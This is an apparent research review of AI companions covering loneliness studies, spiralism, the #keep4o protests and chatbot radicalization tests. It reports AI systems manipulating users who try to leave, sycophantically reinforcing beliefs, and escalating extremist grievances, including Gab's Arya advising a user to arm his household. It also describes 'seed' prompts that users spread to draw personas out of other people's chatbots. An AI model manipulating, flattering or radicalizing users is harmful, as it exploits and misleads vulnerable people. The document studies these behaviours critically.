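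It is less clear that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.AI advertises that its users create the characters. A language model playing a possessive boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves, even if nobody at the company told it to. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

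De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Participants received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Bold figures differ significantly from those for the neutral reply.

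| Type of reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | **0.98** | 48 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 21% | **0.93** | **70** |
| Demands an answer | 20% | **1.46** | **60** |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | **3.60** | 43 |
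| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | **1.59** | **74** |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the figure is that high mainly because people who got a neutral reply did almost nothing afterwards.

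Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to write more after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. One participant who was less polite wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

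These experiments are good evidence that the replies delay people, but weak evidence that they exploit a need to belong. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, the hint worked just as well after five minutes as after 15, so it seems to work like a cliffhanger. Guilt, which would depend more on a relationship, had no detectable effect. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently to "I need you!"

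The table shows that begging and physical restraint make people want to quit, so a company has a commercial reason to remove them. But the hint kept people longest and had no measurable effect on whether they intended to quit the app or criticize it to others, so a company that tests different replies and keeps whatever works would end up using it.

### What companions do to loneliness

AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, whereas watching YouTube did not. When people used a companion daily for a week, their loneliness fell most on the first day. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did.

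A longer comparison with human company was less favorable to chatbots. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison may have been a little unfair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

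The best-known trial comes from MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice).

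In one version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, although this advantage faded with heavy use. But in an abstract on MIT's website, they report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so the benefit of voice is doubtful.

Both versions report that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and the average was only 5.3 minutes a day. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

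Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that at each of four surveys, 26–30% of participants said they had used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice about their lives. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

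The evidence that chatbot use worsens loneliness comes from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, lower connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict lower connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys, and another change in their lives could have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

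### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. A person can feel better after every conversation and still be no less lonely at the end of the year. Kirk and colleagues found both effects in the same people. Warm versions of the AI improved participants' mood right after a conversation, though less so as the weeks passed. After a month, there was no detectable difference between warm and cold versions in loneliness, social connection, depression or general well-being. People who had discussed their feelings with the AI were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed British government policy.

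What a user would otherwise be doing also matters. An AI companion compares well with watching YouTube but badly with talking to a fellow student who is also new on campus and might become a friend. For someone who is housebound or works nights, the realistic alternative may be YouTube. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* quotes Dunn's advice that a starving person who has only potato chips should eat them, but shouldn't let them replace better food.

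Self-selection probably explains some of the worst results. If lonely people talk to chatbots longer, heavy users will be lonelier even if the chatbot does them no harm. Folk and Dunn's survey supports this explanation, since isolation came before increased use. It also suggests that chatbot use increases loneliness, so the two could reinforce each other. Experiments that assign everyone a similar amount of chatting would miss this feedback loop, because it depends on people being free to chat more as they get lonelier.

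Average results can hide large differences between users. In a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users (PhillyVoice, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds*, 2026), those with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support reported lower well-being (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. Neither result shows cause and effect, and the trials mostly recruited ordinary adults or students. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, the group companies are most tempted to offer them to.

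Chatbots may do more good when they lead users back to other people. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it in real life. A company that makes money from time spent in its app has little reason to build a companion that does this well.

### Whether a user could fuse with an AI

According to Swann and colleagues, people can fuse with a romantic partner or a brand, so a companion that combines the two is a plausible target for fusion. Attachment to a companion can be strong: De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play. Users don't have to believe that the companion is a person, since Manoli and colleagues found people who were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities. But attachment can exist without fusion,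 in which a person feels at one with the other and will make sacrifices for them.

*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that might look like evidence of such oneness. In it, 92 Americans rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 personality traits, chatted with GPT-4o for about nine minutes, and rated themselves again. GPT-4o completed the same questionnaire. Among the 46 who discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, the total gap between their self-ratings and GPT-4o's shrank by about 9%, or roughly 2 points per trait. The gap did not change significantly among those who discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet.

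Most people in the personal group (33 of 46) noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The shift was larger in longer conversations, and participants also became slightly more similar to one another. Li and colleagues consider the shift short-term but suspect it could build up with repeated use.

People's self-ratings could move closer to GPT-4o's for a simpler reason than merging with the AI. GPT-4o presumably rates itself as friendly and patient, and people who have just spent nine minutes discussing their hopes with an encouraging listener may rate themselves more generously too, even if GPT-4o's personality had no influence on them. A group that discussed the same topics with a grumpy chatbot would help to separate the two explanations.

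In fusion the personal self stays strong, so becoming more like GPT-4o would not count as fusion, even if its personality did cause the shift. People whose self-ratings shifted more also felt more strongly that they and the chatbot had shared thoughts and feelings. This result is more relevant because that feeling is close to feeling understood, which increased fusion with groups in Gómez's experiments. In Kirk's trial, however, the feeling of being understood declined over the month, and it declined faster with the warm versions. If feeling understood produces fusion, fusion with ordinary companions may become less likely within weeks.

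A chatbot doesn't seem to create a close relationship with a user by claiming to have one. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 short conversations, in which the chatbot displayed one of 13 companion-like behaviors, one of two opposite behaviors or none in particular. In the first study, 628 Americans rated the chatbots, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did. On average, companion-like behavior slightly reduced how much people liked and trusted the chatbot. In both studies, people liked and trusted the chatbot less, and found it less humanlike, when it claimed a romantic relationship with the user.

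In one of the study's examples, the chatbot answers a request for information with "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking". Most people would find this creepy from a stranger they had asked for information. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and affectionate language is often embarrassing to outsiders. Someone who chose a romantic companion and has talked to it for months might welcome "my darling". So the study suggests that a chatbot can't produce fusion by announcing a bond to a stranger, but it doesn't rule out a bond that develops gradually.

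None of these studies reports a measure of fusion, and the sacrifices they observed were tiny. At the end of Kirk's trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer trial. Saying goodbye is a sign of affection or good manners, but it doesn't show that someone would sacrifice their life.

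### One partner or a group

A bond with a single AI companion lacks most of what makes groups politically powerful. Members of a group share some idea of what "people like us" believe, may think less of someone who stops believing it, and can usually name an outgroup. A companion that asks about a user's day and says it missed him provides none of this, unless it also speaks for a cause or introduces him to other people who love the same product.

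A user might still pick up a companion's politics the way people pick up a spouse's, through trust, repetition and a wish to avoid arguments. Kirk's trial gives some support for the early steps of this process. Warm versions of the AI made people slightly more willing to share personal information and slightly more inclined to rely on it, for instance by acting on its advice.

This may not change people's political views. In Genç's charity experiment, a chatbot's personality affected trust but not donations. In the longest test, an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant's hidden arguments about basic income barely changed people's views. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much political effect, and that open persuasion would be easier for regulators to control and more likely to annoy customers. But their assistant was built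 to be useful rather than loved, so a companion might be more persuasive.

The clearest change of opinion in Kirk's trial was about AI itself. After a month, people who had used warm versions were 11 points more inclined to say that AI seemed conscious, and 5 points more inclined to believe that it really was. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief. Such beliefs could matter politically if voters have to decide whether AI systems deserve legal protection, or whether a company may switch off a companion that its users believe can suffer. However, the warm versions talked as if they had feelings, so participants may have believed what they were told without feeling any loyalty to the AI.

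The existing evidence that attachment to an AI companion can be a route to political influence is indirect and weak. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving people companions of different warmth for several months and then having every companion make the same political argument. If the warmer companions persuaded more people, that would show that attachment can increase political influence.

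## Communities that form around an AI system

Some people who become attached to an AI look for others who feel the same way. Since late 2024, they have formed a loose spiritual movement called spiralism, protested the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and created forums for people with AI partners. Members of these groups can encourage, recruit and shame one another, so research on human groups applies to them more directly than to someone alone with a chatbot.

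### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, people began posting mystical texts on Reddit that they had produced with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, "recursion" and "resonance", and many posters believed they had awakened a conscious being. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), and Miles Klee then reported on it for Rolling Stone. One believer, David, told the magazine, "These beings do not arise from prompts or jailbreaks" (quoted by CultNEWS101 (2025)).

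Lopez manually searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found that many followed a similar course. In April, a user would report that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May, the user would introduce its persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto, and call the two of them a "dyad". The dyad then took on a project, such as campaigning for AI rights, starting a subreddit, or spreading "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. By July, some accounts were posting almost entirely AI-written text.

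Strangers could arrive at the same vocabulary because they were using the same model. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. Anthropic has reported that copies of its Claude model tend to drift toward discussing consciousness and spirituality when they talk to each other, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* (2025). But once people were sharing seeds, they were also copying each other, so similarities between later texts are weaker evidence that the themes arose independently.

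The timing suggests a link to GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated the model on March 27. The notoriously flattering update that OpenAI withdrew came at the end of April, too late to have started the surge. The link to GPT-4o is a reasonable inference, but it rests only on these dates. Lopez also names psychedelic drugs, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of who became involved, but this is only an impression because there was no comparison group of other Reddit users.

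Lopez's explanation is more speculative. She argues that most of these personas behave like parasites because they feed users' false beliefs and get users to spread them, whether or not this is intended. She also thinks it possible that the personas are conscious or are preparing for an AI takeover.

A commenter on the post objected that someone could also describe Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, but would miss that Christians believe it is true. People who think they are helping a trapped, sentient being are probably mistaken, but their behavior is ordinary altruism. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post by another writer, starts from the parasite analogy and examines what it predicts. I think the commenter's account better explains recruitment, since it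 doesn't require chatbots to have any goals.

Moderators of ordinary subreddits removed Spiralists' posts, and Lopez reports that this often led the users to found their own forums. Activity declined noticeably from August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and about half of the users she had followed later seemed inactive, according to Mindplex.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI responded by restoring the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

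In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote that without GPT-4o, a companion named Rui is "not Rui". But most posts fit none of the study's categories, so grieving users were only some of the people posting.

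Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Language about rights appeared in 52% of posts that used coercive words such as "forced", compared with 15% of other posts. Posts with coercive words were no more likely to express grief. However, only 31 posts used such words, and someone who writes "forced" is already close to talking about rights.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 48% made at least one demand. The table shows those demands, and a post could make more than one.

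| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
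| Preserve the model for the long term, for example by releasing it publicly | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

GPT-4o mini classified the posts. Wu has so far checked its reliability only on users' reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o, in a sample of 200 posts, so the figures for users' demands are provisional.

OpenAI and its staff gave the protesters several grievances to unite around. During the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A member of its technical staff later wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". About 11% of the classifiable posts were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions.

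Lopez wonders whether it was more than luck that GPT-4o helped inspire the campaign. Neither Lai nor Wu presents evidence that the model organized it, and the users had their own reasons for campaigning.

### Forums for people with AI partners

The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened in December 2024. It had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues analyzed its 1,506 top-ranked posts for *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). By the time of a later study, it had more than 75,000. Members introduce their partners, share AI-generated couple photographs and show off wedding rings. More posts described relationships that began by accident (10.2%) than ones the user had sought (6.5%). ChatGPT appeared as the partner's platform in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%, although Replika users have their own forum.

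Members have developed a shared vocabulary mainly by solving the same technical problem of keeping an AI partner's personality stable. One advised others to save a description of their companion's "voice DNA" and reuse it whenever its personality drifted. Some people found the forum through posts elsewhere that mocked it. One such newcomer was "SO shocked (and relieved) to see people like me".

When a company retires a model, everyone whose AI partner runs on it could lose that partner. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied 41,867 posts and comments from the same forum, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. A third of the discussion was about model changes or ways to cope with them. The forum's mood had been improving until GPT-5 was released, then began to decline, though the daily changes were tiny.

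These forums also cover a wider range of topics than their names suggest. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities and found that only 45% concerned the user's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favored relationships. Much of the rest was about bots in general, and 85% of those posts contained no emotional language from the user.

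### Attachment to the group

Lopez, Lai, Wu, Pataranutaporn and Lee all studied what people wrote or said about their experiences. None reported a measure of identity fusion, but several of its known causes are present.

The most obvious thing these communities offer is the feeling of being understood. In the subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 28.5% of posts sought validation from other members and 18.6% offered support. One member, after years of feeling alone, was "desperate to be understood". Being understood by other members resembles the process in Gómez's experiments more closely than a private chat with an AI does, because the understanding comes from a group.

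When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, thousands of people also suffered the same loss on the same day, and many reflected on it together in public. Whitehouse explains identity fusion as the result of shared suffering followed by reflection. But OpenAI soon restored the model, and many users had lost a useful tool rather than a friend. Users' fates were also less tied together than they seemed. Lai argues that users protested because they saw their companions as inseparable from GPT-4o and so could not take them elsewhere, but some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved their companions to Claude or Grok.

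Spiralists come closer to believing that they share an essence. Their chatbots give them titles such as "Flamebearer" and tell them they are among the first to see a new era. Exclusion from other forums may have strengthened their bond, as ostracism does in people already strongly fused with a group.

A member's strong attachment might be to the AI rather than to the other members. One r/MyBoyfriendIsAI member reported applying for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o and "get my baby back". This shows a willingness to sacrifice for an AI partner, but not necessarily for the forum. Researchers could separate the two attachments by asking members to complete the fusion scale once for the AI and once for the group, both before and after a model's retirement. They could also try estimating fusion from existing posts, using Wright, An and Ahn's text-based method.

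### The comparison with cults

Headline writers have been quick to use the word "cult", as in Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Spiralism does have a private language, grand titles and a promise of hidden knowledge, and its followers are eager to recruit others. Some followers dropped their previous interests almost entirely, at least in their Reddit activity.

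Spiralism lacks some features that people usually associate with cults. According to Mindplex, experts Klee consulted pointed out that it has no leader, puts no pressure on members and is easy to join. It also seems easy to leave, since many of the users Lopez followed have gone quiet. Gizmodo reports that Lopez rejected the cult label when she spoke to Rolling Stone, because the AI systems were not coordinating and people were organizing themselves.

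A cult leader makes followers serve the leader's wishes, while a chatbot tends to adapt to the user's. This weakens the reply that each user's chatbot acts as a personal cult leader, one that is always available and tells the user that he has been chosen. Lopez even found personas that opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did. Thousands of chatbots this agreeable would have trouble holding their users to a single doctrine.

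A human could supply the missing leadership. Mindplex describes an influencer who built a custom AI model and promised that it would help users reach higher awareness. Whoever writes the system prompt for such a model can change what it tells all followers at once. If the followers also met one another and paid the influencer, the comparison with a cult would be much stronger.

The term "cult" fits the other two groups poorly. The #keep4o protesters mostly wanted a company to explain itself and keep selling them a product. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban politics and require posts to be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads. They also ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, which a cult built around an AI would be very unlikely to do.

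Members still enforce some of these boundaries harshly. An interviewee told Lee and colleagues that people who bring up "emergent behavior" on Reddit are often told they are mentally ill, and that the two camps have drifted apart. Interviewees also tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups, which protect members from harassment by outsiders but leave fewer people to disagree if the group's beliefs become dangerous.

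### Isolation and support

Chatbots may do more to isolate people in private beliefs than to bring them together. A chatbot fits its replies to one person, who doesn't need anyone else to agree. OpenAI estimates that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week write things that could point to mania or psychosis (Michigan Public, 2026). That is hundreds of thousands of people, several times the membership of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The two figures count very different things, but the gap between them suggests that anyone looking only at forums would miss most of the people at risk.

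Spiralism shows that the two problems can occur in sequence. Its adherents typically reached their beliefs alone with a chatbot and only then found others who had received similar messages. To someone who already half believes, a stranger with the same revelation probably looks like independent confirmation, but the messages may be similar because both people used GPT-4o.

Forums can also make people less isolated. Lee's interviewees said their communities helped them feel less alone and gave them somewhere to talk without being judged. About half of the 13 described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent. Many people with AI partners hide them from family and friends, so a forum may be the only place where other people know about an important part of their lives.

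Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a clear net benefit from the AI relationship itself in 25.4% of posts and net harm in 3.0%. Posts also described reduced loneliness (12.2%), emotional dependence (9.5%), avoidance of human relationships (4.3%) and suicidal thoughts (1.7%). These were the most popular posts in a forum that exists to support such relationships, and people badly hurt by an AI partner may have left or never joined. The figures therefore can't show that benefits outnumber harms among users in general.

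Some people hurt by their conversations with chatbots have formed a support group. Michigan Public describes members who spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that continually affirmed them. One member, James, had believed he was communicating with a "digital god".

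## Private conversations that reinforce a grievance

James had nobody in the conversation to tell him that he wasn't talking to a god. Researchers writing for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, worry about the same privacy when a user brings a chatbot a grievance. Their report, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), uses the term "closed loop" for a long, private conversation that can reinforce a grievance because no outsider interrupts or disagrees.

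### How the loop is supposed to work

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his company promoted a woman over him because of her sex. The chatbot replies that this sounds unfair. The next evening he says that the company no longer promotes men at all, and the chatbot accepts this and says that many men feel the same way. By the end of the month he may be saying that women run the country. A friend might have disagreed with him on the first evening and told him that the woman was better at the job.

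In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation says that private conversations with AI have fewer of the checks and balances found on other platforms. The foundation works with governments and technology companies against violent extremism online.

UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, makes a stronger claim. It describes a mathematical model in which the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is to begin with. The user in the model is perfectly rational and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule:

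odds after a reply = odds before it × (chance of that reply if he is right ÷ chance of it if he is wrong)

Say the man starts by giving his theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, so he reaches 50% after two replies and 89% after five. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, its replies are not evidence for his theory, and he should still be at 20%.

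In this example, the spiral depends on the man mistaking agreement for evidence. Someone who knew that a chatbot agreed with everybody could discount its agreement, as people discount a salesman's compliments. Facts from the chatbot are harder to discount. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of facts people see, separate from models' tendency to make facts up. A sycophantic model gives the examples one would expect if the user's theory were true, instead of examples typical of the world. The man might hear about five real lawsuits by men who lost promotions, and confirming that they were real would only make him more confident.

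### What agreeable chatbots do to people's opinions

The most direct evidence from human participants comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how much they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no special instructions, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them.

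Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbot and tended to see it as unbiased. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' worry that this "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" could create echo chambers.

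The researchers also found that one-sided facts accounted for the change in people's views, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. That fits Hackenburg's finding that persuasion comes mostly from factual claims. It also suggests that a chatbot could sympathize with an angry user without making his opinions more extreme if it gave him facts from both sides.

The experiment shows that one step in the loop occurs, at least for an hour or so. This is far from radicalization, since someone who moves from supporting gun control to strongly supporting it is still near the bottom of McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid. The validating chatbot was also following instructions to validate, which most products don't have.

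An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is closer to ordinary use, although participants were only trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI. One group of 105 people used a GPT model with its default behavior, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations). Individual changes varied so much that a large minority probably became less confident. People who instead saw random sequences that fit the true rule discovered it about five times as often, because some of those sequences contradicted their guesses.

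Even without instructions to flatter, a model can keep people from finding out that they are wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that current models already tend to side with the user. But a number puzzle doesn't involve personal humiliation, and neither experiment followed people for weeks to see whether they came back with a stronger version of the same complaint.

### ISD's test of ten systems

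Dukić and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to users with a grievance against Jews, women or migrants. Two analysts played the user, who was curious in some conversations (a phase the researchers call priming), already held extremist views in others (reinforcement), and wanted to act on those views in the rest (behavioral escalation). Each analyst had one ten-prompt conversation with every chatbot for each combination of topic and phase, which produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies.

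Every conversation opened with two standard prompts. A curious user might ask why women get all the breaks, while one who wanted to act might ask for concrete steps to stop "demographic suicide". The analysts then used suggested follow-ups or wrote their own. Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A score of 4 or more, counted as high risk in the table, meant the reply clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or did worse.

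| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 | Change in risk from first reply to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
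| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

Arya, Gab's right-wing chatbot, encouraged or escalated extremist ideas in 97% of its replies to users who were only curious, and it was no worse at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. It often brought up conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned, such as the claim that Jews are behind feminism. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes its advice to a user worried about crime by migrants: "Arm your household now." Arya also proposed a patrol of "trusted White men". Dukić and colleagues report that no system encouraged violence and that Arya strongly favored legal methods, but this seems too favorable a description of that advice.

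The other nine systems gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. These replies appeared in at most a third of the 162 conversations, and probably fewer, since they became more common in later turns and 22 came from Nomi alone. Uncritical validation, the researchers' term for accepting the user's framing without challenging it, was a much more common problem, at about 20% of the nine systems' replies. Slightly more than half actively challenged the user.

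Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated. It responded to the direction of the whole conversation and suggested that the user talk to people he trusted. ChatGPT also gave no high-risk replies, though its average risk rose slightly. Newer versions have replaced several of these models, so the ranking is a little out of date.

Systems could sympathize with users without agreeing with them. Character.AI and ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings most often, in more than 40% of replies, yet both had risk scores below the average for mainstream systems. Across all ten systems, sympathy appeared in 39% of replies that offered counterarguments and in only 4% of those that encouraged or escalated extremist ideas.

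### The companion gap and the rise in risk

AI companions had an average risk score of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for general-purpose chatbots. They made up a third of the mainstream systems but gave 33 of the 54 high-risk replies. Their replies were high-risk about three times as often (6.1% against 1.9%).

Three products are a small sample for a conclusion about companions, however. Nomi produced two-thirds of the companions' high-risk replies, and Character.AI had a lower average risk than Gemini or Llama. The analysts had also set up the companions as friends who were "judgement-free, edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth", which may explain some of the gap. Many lonely young men would probably choose similar settings, so the test is realistic for them, but it doesn't show how a companion with a gentler personality behaves.

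Average risk among the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi accounts for about a third of that rise. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that in one conversation Nomi began by rejecting misogynist ideas and ended by saying "I will no longer defend feminism".

Dukić and colleagues suggest that a model's early caution may be diluted as a conversation gets longer, or that training to please users may pull it toward their views. Another possible explanation is that the later prompts were more difficult, because the analysts were told to press harder wherever a model validated a harmful idea or contradicted itself. The systems that slipped first would then have faced the most pressure. Giving every system the same ten-prompt script would help separate the effect of the analysts' prompting from the models' own tendencies.

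The same caution applies to the finding that chatbots persist in a pattern once it starts. When a mainstream system validated the user uncritically, it did so again in the next reply 39% of the time, about twice the overall rate. Nomi and Replika validated the user in nearly half of their replies, so they would produce much of this apparent persistence even if each reply were independent of the last.

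The mainstream systems did not become much more careful when the user was closer to acting. Their average risk score was 1.8 for curious users, 1.6 for committed ones and 1.7 for those who wanted to act. The researchers had expected it to fall. The roughly level score implies some adjustment, since the prompts got worse, but a person asking what to do about "white genocide" should get a better answer than a person asking a rude question about immigration.

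In conversations about women, some mainstream systems recommended influencers such as Andrew Tate and online communities of men who avoid women. These replies were perhaps the most worrying, because they directed users to people who could provide the network in Kruglanski's model of radicalization.

### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A terrorist murdered 51 people and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. In 2026 the foundation tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. Mackenzie Rice, who advises the foundation, said in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that most safety work on terrorism had focused on practical help with tasks such as planning attacks or making weapons. Her team wanted to test what happens earlier, while someone is still developing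 the motivation to cause harm.

For *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice wrote opening messages based on research into real extremists' online activity. A panel that included people who help others leave violent movements then checked whether the messages were realistic. An AI system played the user for the rest of each conversation, and judges scored the conversation as a whole. The team planned to compare AI judges with human ones but treat the experts' judgment as the standard.

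Elevate separates two kinds of conversation that ISD's phases mix together. In "exploration" scenarios, the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to refuse or answer only in part. In "expression" scenarios, the user talks about a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. A refusal could be right for the first user but might convince the second that only extremists will listen to him.

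The foundation developed three criteria in workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The most basic is avoiding ideological escalation. A chatbot can fail it either by endorsing an idea the user has expressed or by introducing the idea itself. ISD's results show why the criterion should cover both, since Nomi mostly went along with its users while Arya introduced ideas unprompted.

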